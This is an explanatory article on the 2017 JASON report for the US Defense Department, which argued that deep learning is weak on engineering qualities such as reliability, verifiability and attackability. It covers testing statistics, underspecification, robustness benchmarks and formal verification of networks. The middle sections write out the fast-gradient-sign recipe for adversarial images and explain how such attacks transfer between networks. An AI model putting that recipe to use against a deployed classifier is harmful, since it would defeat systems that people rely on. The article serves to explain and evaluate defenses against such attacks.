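# The 2017 JASON report on artificial intelligence and the engineering "ilities" of military systems

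## What the Pentagon asked JASON in 2016

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is an unclassified study that JASON, a group of independent scientists, wrote for the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. In the fourth chapter, JASON argued that deep learning, the technique behind most progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2010, was weak on the "ilities", the engineers' term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability that a whole system needs over its working life. JASON suggested that time alone might not fix this weakness, because the nature of trained networks could make these qualities hard to achieve.

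### The advisers

JASON began in January 1960, after the launch of Sputnik, when about twenty atomic physicists, most of them theorists, came together to advise the government on nuclear matters. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of a founding member, took the name from the Greek myth. Half a century later, the science writer Finkbeiner (2011) described the group in *JASON past, present, and future* as 30 to 40 scientists, mostly eminent academics with top-secret clearances. Only half were physicists. They met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions from five to ten government agencies. The questions had to be specific enough to have technical answers, and JASON stayed out of policy. Between half and three-quarters of its studies were secret.

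JASON picks its own members, although DoD picks most of its other scientific advisers. Around 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and administered the rest, told the group to admit three people of DARPA's choosing. JASON refused and lost the money. The office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering provided new funds and later commissioned the AI study.

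The arrangement broke down again in spring 2019, when DoD let its open-ended contract expire. A spokesperson said the research office needed only one study, not the several it had expected (*Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, Defense News, 2019). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, took the group over for a time. Congress then required DoD to keep a contract with JASON and, according to the American Institute of Physics, to give 180 days' notice before ending it. *JASON Abides*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that DoD still requested no money for the group in the following budget, so the House added $3 million.

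JASON was active in 2026. In March, the MITRE Corporation, the nonprofit that administers the group, released *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a JASON study that Congress had ordered on the plutonium in US warheads. The study dealt with the NNSA's research, so it does not show whether JASON still has a DoD contract.

The influence of JASON reports inside the government is hard to judge. Finkbeiner noted that the group does not formally track what becomes of its studies. A former intelligence official told Defense News that he or she had come across only one in more than ten years, and that it "didn't really represent reality." The AI report is easy to check because it is public and based on published research.

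### The commission

In 2016 the Pentagon saw AI as the key technology of its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain an advantage over rivals of nearly equal strength. The first offset had been nuclear weapons and the second precision-guided munitions. The plan included learning systems that react faster than people can, and autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

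The sponsor began its written instructions by complaining that self-driving cars, marine survey robots and planetary probes worked reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but showed "very limited robustness" in the open, uncertain ones that DoD cares about. It saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any task a human can, as the remedy, and most of its questions were about whether the science for AGI existed. JASON answered that it mostly did not, and judged AGI to be at most a small part of AI's relevance to DoD.

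In its fourth question, the Pentagon cited the *Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence* of January 2015, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It asked of AI agents, "can we trust these agents to perform correctly?", and whether anyone could verify and validate them, with enough built-in security and control to ensure that they do what their owners want. "Verification and validation of AI agents is, at present, immature," JASON replied, adding that DoD had a considerable opportunity to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline in which the ilities were under proper control.

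The sponsor had not used the word "ilities"; JASON introduced it in its reply. The sponsor had started from prominent scientists' fears about where AI might lead, which the report elsewhere said most computer scientists considered "at best uninformed." JASON set those fears aside and kept the practical part of the question, which applies to a target-recognition program as much as to any imagined general intelligence. In its January 2017 summary of the report, the Federation of American Scientists singled out the difficulty of validating AI applications as a major obstacle for DoD.

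JASON heard from seventeen speakers over three days, June 27 and 28 and July 6, 2016. Nine were academics, including Stuart Russell and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the field's main scientific association. Peter Norvig came from Google. The other seven were government officials: two from the sponsor's office, one each from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and three from the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force. JASON said the speakers bore no responsibility for its findings.

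The study covered only unclassified basic research, which DoD budgets label "6.1". JASON received no briefing on any system that DoD was developing or on any "program of record" (an acquisition program with approved funding). No speaker came from the DoD organizations that test weapons. The report's conclusions about the ilities are therefore based on how deep learning works and on published research about it. The report contains no failure rates from a fielded military system and no account of a DoD test team trying and failing to evaluate a neural network, so the strength of its conclusions depends on its reasoning.

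### What the ilities are

A truck's functions might include carrying eight tons and climbing a given slope. Its ilities are a different sort of property. They concern how long the truck keeps doing these things, who can repair it, how anyone would know that it meets its specification, and what happens when an enemy interferes with it.

JASON named a number of ilities without defining any. Several have older definitions. MIL-STD-721C, a 1981 military standard on reliability terms, defines reliability and maintainability. The IEEE, the professional society of electrical and computer engineers, has defined debugging, robustness and what makes a software requirement verifiable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has defined accountability and vulnerability for computer security. Evolvability, fragility and attackability have no comparably established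 definitions, so readers have to rely on the ordinary engineering meanings.

| Quality | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that an item performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions (MIL-STD-721C) | The chance that a driverless supply truck finishes a ten-hour run without breaking down |
| Maintainability | How well personnel of stated skill, using set procedures and resources, can keep an item in a specified condition or restore it (MIL-STD-721C) | Mechanics at a forward base replace the truck's camera and get it driving correctly again without help from the manufacturer |
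| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to the one person or component that took it (NIST) | After a mistaken strike, investigators establish which component identified the target and which officer approved the attack |
| Verifiability | The existence of a finite, affordable way to check that a product meets a requirement (IEEE) | Testers can check "detects 95 of 100 tanks at two kilometers in daylight"; they cannot check "detects every tank" |
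| Debug-ability | The ease with which engineers can detect, locate and correct a fault (from the IEEE's definition of debugging) | A drone turns the wrong way when it loses its satellite signal, and engineers find the faulty instruction and fix it |
| Evolvability | The ease with which engineers can adapt a system already in service to new needs | A target-recognition system has to cope with a vehicle that the enemy introduced last month |
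| Fragility | A tendency to fail when conditions change slightly; the reverse of robustness, which the IEEE defines as correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions | The system recognizes a clean tank and misses the same tank under mud |
| Attackability | The ease with which an adversary can make a system fail; close to what NIST calls vulnerability | The enemy paints a pattern on a tank that makes the system classify it as a bus |

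Some of these definitions fit AI better than others. NIST's definition of accountability, for instance, is narrower than what JASON seems to have meant, since the report raised the term together with legal liability for AI in lethal weapons. An investigator with a complete log of a strike may be able to tell which component erred but not who is responsible.

Reliability is the ility with the most developed mathematics, but its meaning changes for software. For equipment that fails at a constant average rate, the probability of surviving a time t is R(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. A truck with a mean of 500 hours between failures has a 98 percent chance of completing a ten-hour run. Software, which does not wear out, fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. Its reliability therefore depends on the range of inputs that arrive in real use and how often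 each arrives, which makes "under stated conditions" the most important phrase in the military definition when it is applied to software. The same target-recognition program could be excellent in the desert and poor in snow.

The report lists the ilities three times, and no two lists match. The executive summary has reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, evolvability and attackability. Chapter 4 drops accountability and verifiability and adds debug-ability and fragility. The formal findings restore accountability, keep both additions, and include "validation and verification" in place of verifiability. All three lists end with "and so forth." Fragility and attackability are odd entries because they name faults, while the other terms name desirable qualities. Robustness, the opposite of fragility, is on none of the lists, although the sponsor had specifically complained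 of its absence in the instructions.

A claim that deep learning is "weak on the ilities" combines at least eight claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, a network could be easy to update but also easy to fool. JASON also set no threshold for any ility, so readers cannot use the report to determine when one has been achieved.

The fourth question concerned verification and validation (V&V). Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. JASON discussed the possibility of truck convoys in which only the first vehicle has a driver, and such a convoy could pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires each following truck to keep 30 meters behind the one in front. Engineers can verify this on a test track with a measuring instrument. On a real trip,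 however, a traffic light may change when only half the convoy has passed, or the lead driver may take a wrong turn and need all the trucks to reverse. If the specification doesn't cover such events, the trucks can meet it in full and still be useless to a supply unit. DoD's formal process for finding out whether a system works and is fit for use is called test and evaluation, and it draws on both kinds of check.

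### How a neural network gets its behavior

For most of the history of software, verification and validation (V&V) could rely on rules that somebody had written down. For automatic target recognition, engineers once built physical or virtual models of each enemy vehicle, measured them, and coded the measurements into the program by hand. The work was slow, but a reviewer could open the program and find the code for a particular tank.

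A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve: a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they start out as random numbers. To train a network to recognize tanks, a computer runs a photograph that a person has labeled through it and measures the error between the output and the label. The computer then works backward from the last layer to the first, a procedure called back-propagation, to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It does this for the whole collection of photographs, usually in small batches and over tens of passes, until the error stops falling. Engineers write the code that runs this procedure, but nobody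 writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The same code with different parameters might recognize ships, or nothing at all. The distinction between a tank and a truck depends on the combined values of millions or billions of parameters, so a reviewer can't learn how the network will classify a burned-out tank by reading the code.

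## The January 2017 argument that deep learning was weak on the "ilities"

Engineers may be able to make a network dependable even if they can't predict its behavior by reading its code. People built bridges and made soap for centuries before anyone had a theory of either. JASON opened its fourth chapter by asking how far AI had progressed from practice to theory in the same way, then asked whether something about deep learning might prevent it from getting there.

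### From craft to engineering

JASON took its account of how a field becomes engineering from Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, Shaw (1990) examined older engineering fields and concluded that software was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. A field begins as a craft, in which virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition and knowledge spreads slowly. Once it has a market, skilled craftsmen follow established procedures and refine them by trial and error. It becomes professional engineering when it has a science that educated practitioners use to analyze their designs.

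A technology can succeed commercially decades before the science behind it is developed. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) compares Shaw's stages with the history of chemical engineering, in which an industrial process for making alkali began operating in 1823 but George E. Davis did not identify the field's basic operations until 1887. Shaw's later lecture, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, lists as one mark of engineering that "analysis of design predicts properties of implementation." Roman builders learned from bridges that failed, but by about 1850 engineers could formally analyze a bridge's structure.

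JASON's software example was the compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Writing compilers had once been an art but had become a rigorous discipline. In 1994, Gibbs had listed compiler construction among the few isolated parts of software to reach the professional stage. JASON thought that by 2016 the methods for maintaining very large commercial programs had reached it too. Shaw, however, said in a 2015 talk, which InfoQ's *Software* (2015) summarized, that software as a whole had not yet reached that stage, and that the need to do so was greatest for systems that run unattended and whose failures are catastrophic.

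JASON placed AI, and deep learning especially, "somewhere early in the second stage." On Shaw's account that is normal for a young technology, so DoD could have expected the ilities to arrive eventually. JASON gave two reasons to doubt this. Developers rushing for results had moved away from the discipline of software engineering, though they could correct that. The nature of deep neural networks might also make the last step "intrinsically difficult", which would be much harder to correct.

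### Code and parameters

The argument depends on distinguishing the code that builds and runs a network from the parameters that training produces. JASON saw no deep problem with the code. Engineers could write it to professional standards, even under pressure for rapid progress, if they made the effort.

Nobody chooses the parameters, though. Their values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processes it, and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will therefore have different parameters, and JASON expected that they would probably give different answers "in the tails", meaning on rare inputs. Two target-recognition networks might each find 98 out of 100 tanks in a test and still disagree about a tank under a collapsed roof. JASON cited no experiment on this point, though researchers later ran some.

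JASON argued that a network's "un-transparent mass of coefficients" makes it impossible to understand exactly how it works. It concluded that the network's response to all possible inputs is therefore "unknowable", and that engineers will find it hard to address the ilities systematically.

JASON supported this with a geometric argument. A color image 1,000 pixels square consists of three million numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of three million dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Pictures of real things lie on thin, folded surfaces called manifolds, along which one picture can change gradually into another, as when a face turns from left to right. A network has to learn the boundaries between the surfaces for different kinds of objects. JASON held that nobody can fully describe these shapes, and that in such a large space "there will always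 be pockets which are misclassified." As evidence, it cited a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice.

The report is inconsistent about how permanent the problem is. The executive summary says deep learning is weak on the ilities "in its current state of development", and finding 9 calls deep networks "immature" in this respect, which implies that time and money can fix the problem. But the report also suggests that the difficulty may be intrinsic, in which case they may not. JASON had reasonable grounds for calling the technology immature, since the field lacked established engineering practice. The claim of an intrinsic difficulty depended on the geometry and a single striking image, and JASON hedged it with "may" and "it seems plausible."

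### Technical debt

JASON cited a Google workshop paper as evidence that working engineers had noticed the problem, misspelling the lead author's name as "D. Scully." The paper was about technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save effort now but make later changes harder. In that paper, *Machine Learning* (2014), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that machine learning makes it easy to build a complex system quickly and just as easy to run up "massive ongoing maintenance costs." A year later, in the follow-up *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and his co-authors called such costs common in real-world systems.

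One cause they named is entanglement. A trained model blends all its inputs, so engineers can't change one part without affecting the rest. An interview with Sculley, Software Engineering Daily's *Machine Learning and Technical Debt with D. Sculley Holiday Repeat* (2015), is headed by the line "Changing anything changes everything." If the Army replaced a vehicle's infrared camera and retrained the network, the network might also start using the ordinary camera's pictures differently and make mistakes in daylight scenes that had nothing to do with infrared.

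JASON stretched the paper somewhat by describing the technical debt as performance that had advanced faster than deep understanding of what the networks were doing. Sculley and colleagues were writing about machine learning in general and the cost of keeping whole systems running. Their paper is good evidence on maintainability but weak evidence that deep networks are intrinsically hard to verify.

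Another of their remarks, quoted in the foldl.me blog post *Machine learning and technical debt*, bears more directly on verification. They suggested that the main reason to use machine learning is that programmers can't write the desired behavior as ordinary logic without relying on outside data. If engineers could specify what a tank looks like in every condition, they would hardly need a network to recognize one. Without a full specification, nobody can verify the network completely, but testers can check a narrower requirement, such as a set accuracy on a given collection of images.

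### The last 20 percent

In chapter 7, JASON considered what DoD would face if it bought such systems. Meeting 80 percent of a need is sometimes enough for a commercial product, but many military uses require the other 20 percent. These figures are a rule of thumb. In JASON's truck convoy example, highway driving would be the easy part, and the system would also have to cope with flat tires and refueling.

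Some of the missing 20 percent consists of errors that are far more serious than others. Researchers typically set aside part of their data, test the finished model on it, and report an overall accuracy. That figure can mislead if the data do not represent the real world. It also counts mistaking a tank for a truck the same as mistaking an ambulance for a tank. Developers can add training examples to prevent the worst mistakes they foresee, but commercial experience suggested to JASON that nobody foresees them all. JASON concluded that DoD's requirements should address error rates and that testers should probe "outside the boundary of expected behavior" for weaknesses the requirements do not cover.

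Unexpected errors also mean that a system in service may need to change quickly. Finding 11 is that most AI models need at least periodic retraining and that "the acquisition process must cope with this." Engineers had upgraded hand-coded target-recognition programs only occasionally, but they could upgrade a machine-learning model with just new pictures and another round of training. JASON called this an advantage, provided DoD built weapons that could accept frequent upgrades.

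This doesn't fit well with chapter 4, which includes evolvability among the ilities that deep learning had not addressed. Retraining makes a network unusually easy to change, but it is hard to know what else the retraining changed. The weakness is therefore better described as one of verification after an upgrade.

JASON also gave two accounts of self-driving vehicles. According to the executive summary, deep learning had made them practical, and they were "now limited less by technology than by policy." In chapter 7, JASON wrote that autonomous ground vehicles for the military would take "at least a decade of challenging work" and that civilian cars were only just becoming acceptable "in benign environments." Military demands explain part of the difference, since JASON expected tougher performance requirements, though perhaps looser safety standards. But the obstacles it listed, such as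 snow, old lane markings left behind by roadwork, careless children and windblown garbage cans, are technical problems that also occur on civilian streets.

Driving records could not have supported the summary's optimism, so Chapter 7 was the sounder of JASON's two accounts. In April 2016, two months before JASON's briefings, Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. Google's fleet had by then covered about 1.3 million miles.

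### What testing can and can't establish

JASON was right that nobody can know a network's response to every input, but the same is true of ordinary software. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. DoD's established methods also missed some faults in conventional programs. Gibbs described Clementine, a satellite whose software DoD had certified under its rigorous testing standards. In 1994 a bug made the spacecraft fire its thrusters for eleven minutes when it should have been aiming at the moon. It ran out of fuel and so missed its rendezvous with an asteroid.

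Engineers accept this because reliability is a statistical claim about how a system performs on the inputs it meets in real use. Measuring it requires a fair sample of those inputs but not an understanding of the mechanism.

The arithmetic is short. Let R be the probability that a system handles one trial correctly. If the trials are independent, it will pass n of them in a row with probability Rⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that reliability is at least R must run enough trials that a system with reliability of only R would have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing them all. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and solving for n gives

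n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence takes 230 trials without a failure. Demonstrating 99.9 percent reliability at the same confidence takes 2,302, or about 3,900 if one trial fails. Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to get their figure of 275 million miles, treating each mile as a trial.

The formula applies equally to a truck, a hand-written program or a neural network. A test team that showed a target-recognition network 2,302 fairly chosen scenes and saw no mistakes could make the same claim as for any other equipment, without looking at the network's parameters. In this sense a network can be opaque and still demonstrably reliable, so JASON's conclusion that deep learning is weak on reliability does not follow from its being "unknowable".

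But the result holds only if the trials are independent, and 2,302 frames from one flight over one tank are closer to a single trial. The trials must also include enough situations where the most serious errors could occur. To show that the network mistakes an ambulance for a tank less than once in a thousand encounters, testers need 2,302 encounters with ambulances. For very rare disasters, the number of trials required is impossibly large. This limit was known before deep learning. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the RAND authors had overlooked two similar aerospace analyses from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

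The results of even a well-run test may not hold if operating conditions change. Suppose a network is right 99.9 percent of the time in the desert and 90 percent of the time in snow. If a unit that tested it in the desert moves to a place where one scene in ten has snow, the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, even though the network has not changed. Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* described such calculations as assuming "invariance of everything," but still found them useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even under that assumption.

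Retraining also invalidates the result, because the 2,302 successes were recorded with a particular set of parameters. If DoD retrains a model every month, as finding 11 might require, then strictly speaking the count starts again every month. A patch to conventional software raises the same problem, but programmers can often show that the patch affects only one function and concentrate their tests there, whereas retraining can change millions of parameters at once.

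A network's errors do the most damage when an enemy chooses its inputs. An image that the network misclassifies may turn up once in a billion ordinary scenes, too rarely to affect any reliability figure. If an adversary can find that image and paint it on a vehicle, the image will appear every time the vehicle does. Random sampling gives almost no protection against this, and even tiny "pockets" of misclassified images, as JASON called them, become a military problem.

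The part of JASON's case that survives is that engineers can infer less about how a neural network will handle untested inputs than about how a conventional program will. In a conventional program, a rule might make a drone climb whenever it is below 500 meters. A reviewer can see that 200 and 300 meters lead to the same instruction, test a few values near the boundary, and be fairly sure of the rest. A network has no written rule like this, and in 2016 nobody had a dependable way to recover one from the parameters of a large network. Testers therefore knew less before the first trial and had less reason to trust the result once something changed. This is a real weakness in verifiability, debug-ability and resistance to attack, but not in every ility.

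### The proposed remedies

JASON's proposed design remedy was to make the network one component of a hybrid system, supervised by other components that engineers could verify and validate by established methods. JASON pointed to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in which neural networks judge positions and a conventional search explores possible moves. It admitted that AlphaGo's designers had combined the two for other reasons. Its other examples, including speech recognition and web search, were also attempts to improve performance, so none of them showed that a supervisor makes a network safer.

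Supervision works only if the supervisor can check the important condition by itself. On a driverless truck, a simple program with a radar can brake for any object within stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. Target recognition is harder to supervise. A supervisor can forbid fire outside a defined area or require an officer's approval, but to confirm that an object is a tank, it needs its own network that can recognize tanks. JASON also judged that rule-based systems "designed for error-free response", an obvious source of supervisors, were among the parts of AI not about to advance rapidly.

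In recommendation 2, JASON urged DoD to support "a discipline of AI engineering" and so speed the field through Shaw's craft and commercial stages, with a particular focus on the ilities that military missions need. This recommendation fits the evidence better than the claim of intrinsic difficulty does, because much of what JASON asked for in chapter 7 was ordinary engineering work that DoD could begin at once: writing error rates into requirements, testing beyond expected behavior, and allowing for retraining in contracts. But JASON had measured no military system and proposed no metric for any ility, so DoD would first have to decide what to measure.

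## Adversarial examples and brittle networks, from the report's evidence to 2026

JASON ran no experiments of its own. It based its suggestion that the ilities might be intrinsically hard for deep learning on one result from Google. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network labeled it a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then changed the photograph's color values by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network labeled the result a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

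Researchers call such an input an adversarial example: someone has altered it slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The recipe for this one fits on a line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, x′ is the altered image, y is the correct label and θ is the set of network parameters. J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how each color value in the image affects the loss when the parameters are held fixed, whereas training holds the image fixed and calculates the effect of each parameter. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, up or down, and ε sets the size of the step. In the panda experiment ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference in color that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

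### Why a tiny change is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the result with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the model takes a color image 224 pixels square, so that it has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and suppose every weight has the same size m, though some are positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each input by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by

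0.007 × 150,528 × m ≈ 1,054m.

Random noise of the same size pushes the output up about as often as down, so most of it cancels. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

0.007 × √150,528 × m ≈ 2.7m.

The aligned change is nearly 400 times as powerful, although it moves no single value further. A test team that adds camera noise to its images will therefore learn very little about what an enemy could do.

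Deep networks aren't linear, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The evidence was that an attack that assumes linearity works. On handwritten digits, with a much larger step that still left the digits readable, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of the images. Training the network on digits with random noise barely helped. Training it on attacked digits, called adversarial training, cut its error on attacked digits to 17.9 percent and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary ones.

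Redundancy, an engineer's usual remedy for unreliable parts, did not work. The researchers trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, but an attack on the whole group still succeeded 91.1 percent of the time.

### Pockets or broad regions

One of JASON's figures mislabels the change to the image in this experiment as a vector from the panda to the "nearest gibbon boundary". The formula for the change uses only the correct label, "panda", and alters the image so that this label fits worse. The network then classified the image as "gibbon", but the attack did not target that label.

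JASON also got the cause wrong. It took the panda as proof that a space with so many dimensions will always contain misclassified pockets, because the shapes a network has to learn are so intricate. Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite: "Space is not full of pockets of adversarial examples." When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the attack direction, the wrong labels held over a wide range. They attributed the errors to networks' responses being too simple.

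The paper supports part of JASON's geometric account, that a network gives correct answers only on a thin surface around the real data and makes errors everywhere outside it. When given pure random noise, a digit classifier labeled it as a digit with more than 50 percent confidence in 98 percent of cases.

Adversarial examples that fill broad regions are worse for a military buyer than ones confined to small pockets, because an attacker needs only the right direction rather than a precise point. This matters for anything painted on a vehicle and photographed from a changing angle. Attacks also carry over from one network to another. When a deep network and a much simpler model both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. An enemy could therefore develop an attack on its own network and use it against DoD's without stealing the parameters.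 These findings strengthen JASON's conclusion that errors of this kind are likely to be intolerable in defense systems.

JASON's theoretical conclusion is weaker. The report traced the vulnerability to a mass of parameters that nobody can understand. But "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes an attack on a model that told 3s from 7s with a single weight for each pixel, so simple that all its weights could be printed as a picture. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Opacity can't be the cause if a transparent model fails in the same way. The paper points out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent functions that resist attack, so the difficulty is finding those functions by training. It also allows for the alternative conclusion that current types of model are "intrinsically flawed."

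Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples work. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't perceive, so an attacker can change a network's prediction by altering those patterns. This explanation, like the earlier one, doesn't depend on pockets. If they are right, the network has learned its training data correctly, and the fault lies in the data, where using such patterns improves accuracy.

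### Networks that score alike and behave differently

JASON had also predicted, without an experiment, that networks trained differently for the same job would probably disagree on rare inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran a severe test of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. (The colleagues included Sculley, whose warning about technical debt JASON had cited.) They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the computer generates random choices such as the starting parameters. The researchers did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of images.

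The table shows the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
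| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much. A buyer could have learned almost nothing from the standard scores about which copies would do better on those images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but differ elsewhere.

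JASON's prediction was right and, if anything, too mild. Although these copies shared their data and algorithm, a typical pair gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary photographs, which are not rare inputs, and to 51 percent of the photographs in ObjectNet. For BiT the figures were 6 and 25 percent, so more data and a bigger network reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Pixelation was a greater danger than the choice of seed, however. It lowered the accuracy of every copy of ResNet-50 by more than 40 points, while the copies typically differed from their average by 2.4 points. This shared drop is brittleness, which JASON called fragility. Underspecification creates a separate maintenance problem, because a retrained model can match the old one's test score and still behave differently in fog.

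The researchers found the same problem in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions, again changing only the random choices in the last stage. The versions performed about equally well on the usual cameras, but their performance varied more on a camera that was not in the training data. An army that replaced the camera on a driverless truck would face a similar problem.

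Testing under changed conditions helps, but it may not be conclusive. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 follow-up, found some degree of underspecification in all but the simplest tasks and warned that a model can do well in new conditions by accident.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers have worked on defenses against adversarial examples for more than a decade, mostly through adversarial training. They measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack of a stated size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as trucks and frogs. The attacker may shift each color value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, about eight times the change made to the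 panda.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of the leaderboard's defended models with the best ordinary classifiers. The figures below for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from that comparison. The first two figures for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, come from the leaderboard.

| Images and size of attack | Robust accuracy | Same models, no attack | Best undefended model, no attack |
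|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps (most robust model) | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps (top-ranked model) | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps (average of 30 models) | 46.69% | 73.12% | 91.0% |

An attacker can still defeat the best defended network on about one CIFAR-10 image in four, and the defense lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. Some of that measured loss comes from comparing defended networks with undefended ones of different designs. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 when the undefended networks had the same or a similar design, instead of 12 points when the comparison was with the best model of any kind.

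The 75.28 percent figure is probably slightly too high, because it was measured only against AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a different attack lowered the score of a network defended by the same method from 44.78 to 42.25 percent. The ranking is also open to dispute, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that another network holds first place on CIFAR-10.

These numbers don't directly measure military risk. Most of AutoAttack assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters, which an enemy may not know. But an enemy also has no reason to limit changes to eight steps of color. Paint, netting and mud change an image far more than that, and a network can be robust to tiny changes everywhere in a picture and still fail when one part looks completely different.

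### What a verifier can prove

Formal verification can show that no attack of a given size exists, while testing a network with attacks can show only that those attacks failed. The verifier starts from a range of inputs, such as every image within a few color steps of one photograph of a tank. It then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. If the lower bound on the score for "tank" is above the upper bound for every other label, the answer can't change anywhere in that range. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

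In 2017 JASON thought it unclear whether any established kind of verification and validation could be applied to deep learning. The best evidence on this in 2026 comes from an annual contest, in which thirteen tools competed that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, the same number of inputs as the linear model in the panda arithmetic. Some properties allowed a change to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to every pixel.

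The results on a set of small aircraft networks matter more for JASON's argument. These 45 networks advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and each has only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. A property can therefore cover a whole range of flight situations, rather than only the images close to a single one. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found a counterexample in the other 47, so each case gave engineers either a guarantee or a specific fault to fix. For networks of this size, JASON's claim that the response to all possible inputs is "unknowable" is no longer true for a tester's purposes.

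It remains true for image recognition. Each proof about an image classifier covers only one photograph and bounded changes to it. Without a full specification of what a tank looks like, verifiers can prove only that slightly altered images get the same label. Even these proofs often fail. On a set of traffic-sign networks, the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases and proved none.

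Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but a buyer who insists on a guarantee currently has to accept a much worse classifier. One of the contest's CIFAR-10 networks classified 57.19 percent of ordinary images correctly. For 35.49 percent of images, a verifier could prove that the answer was right and that no change of up to eight steps would alter it. The best defended network in Bunzel's comparison has more than twice that score under attack, but it comes with no such proof.

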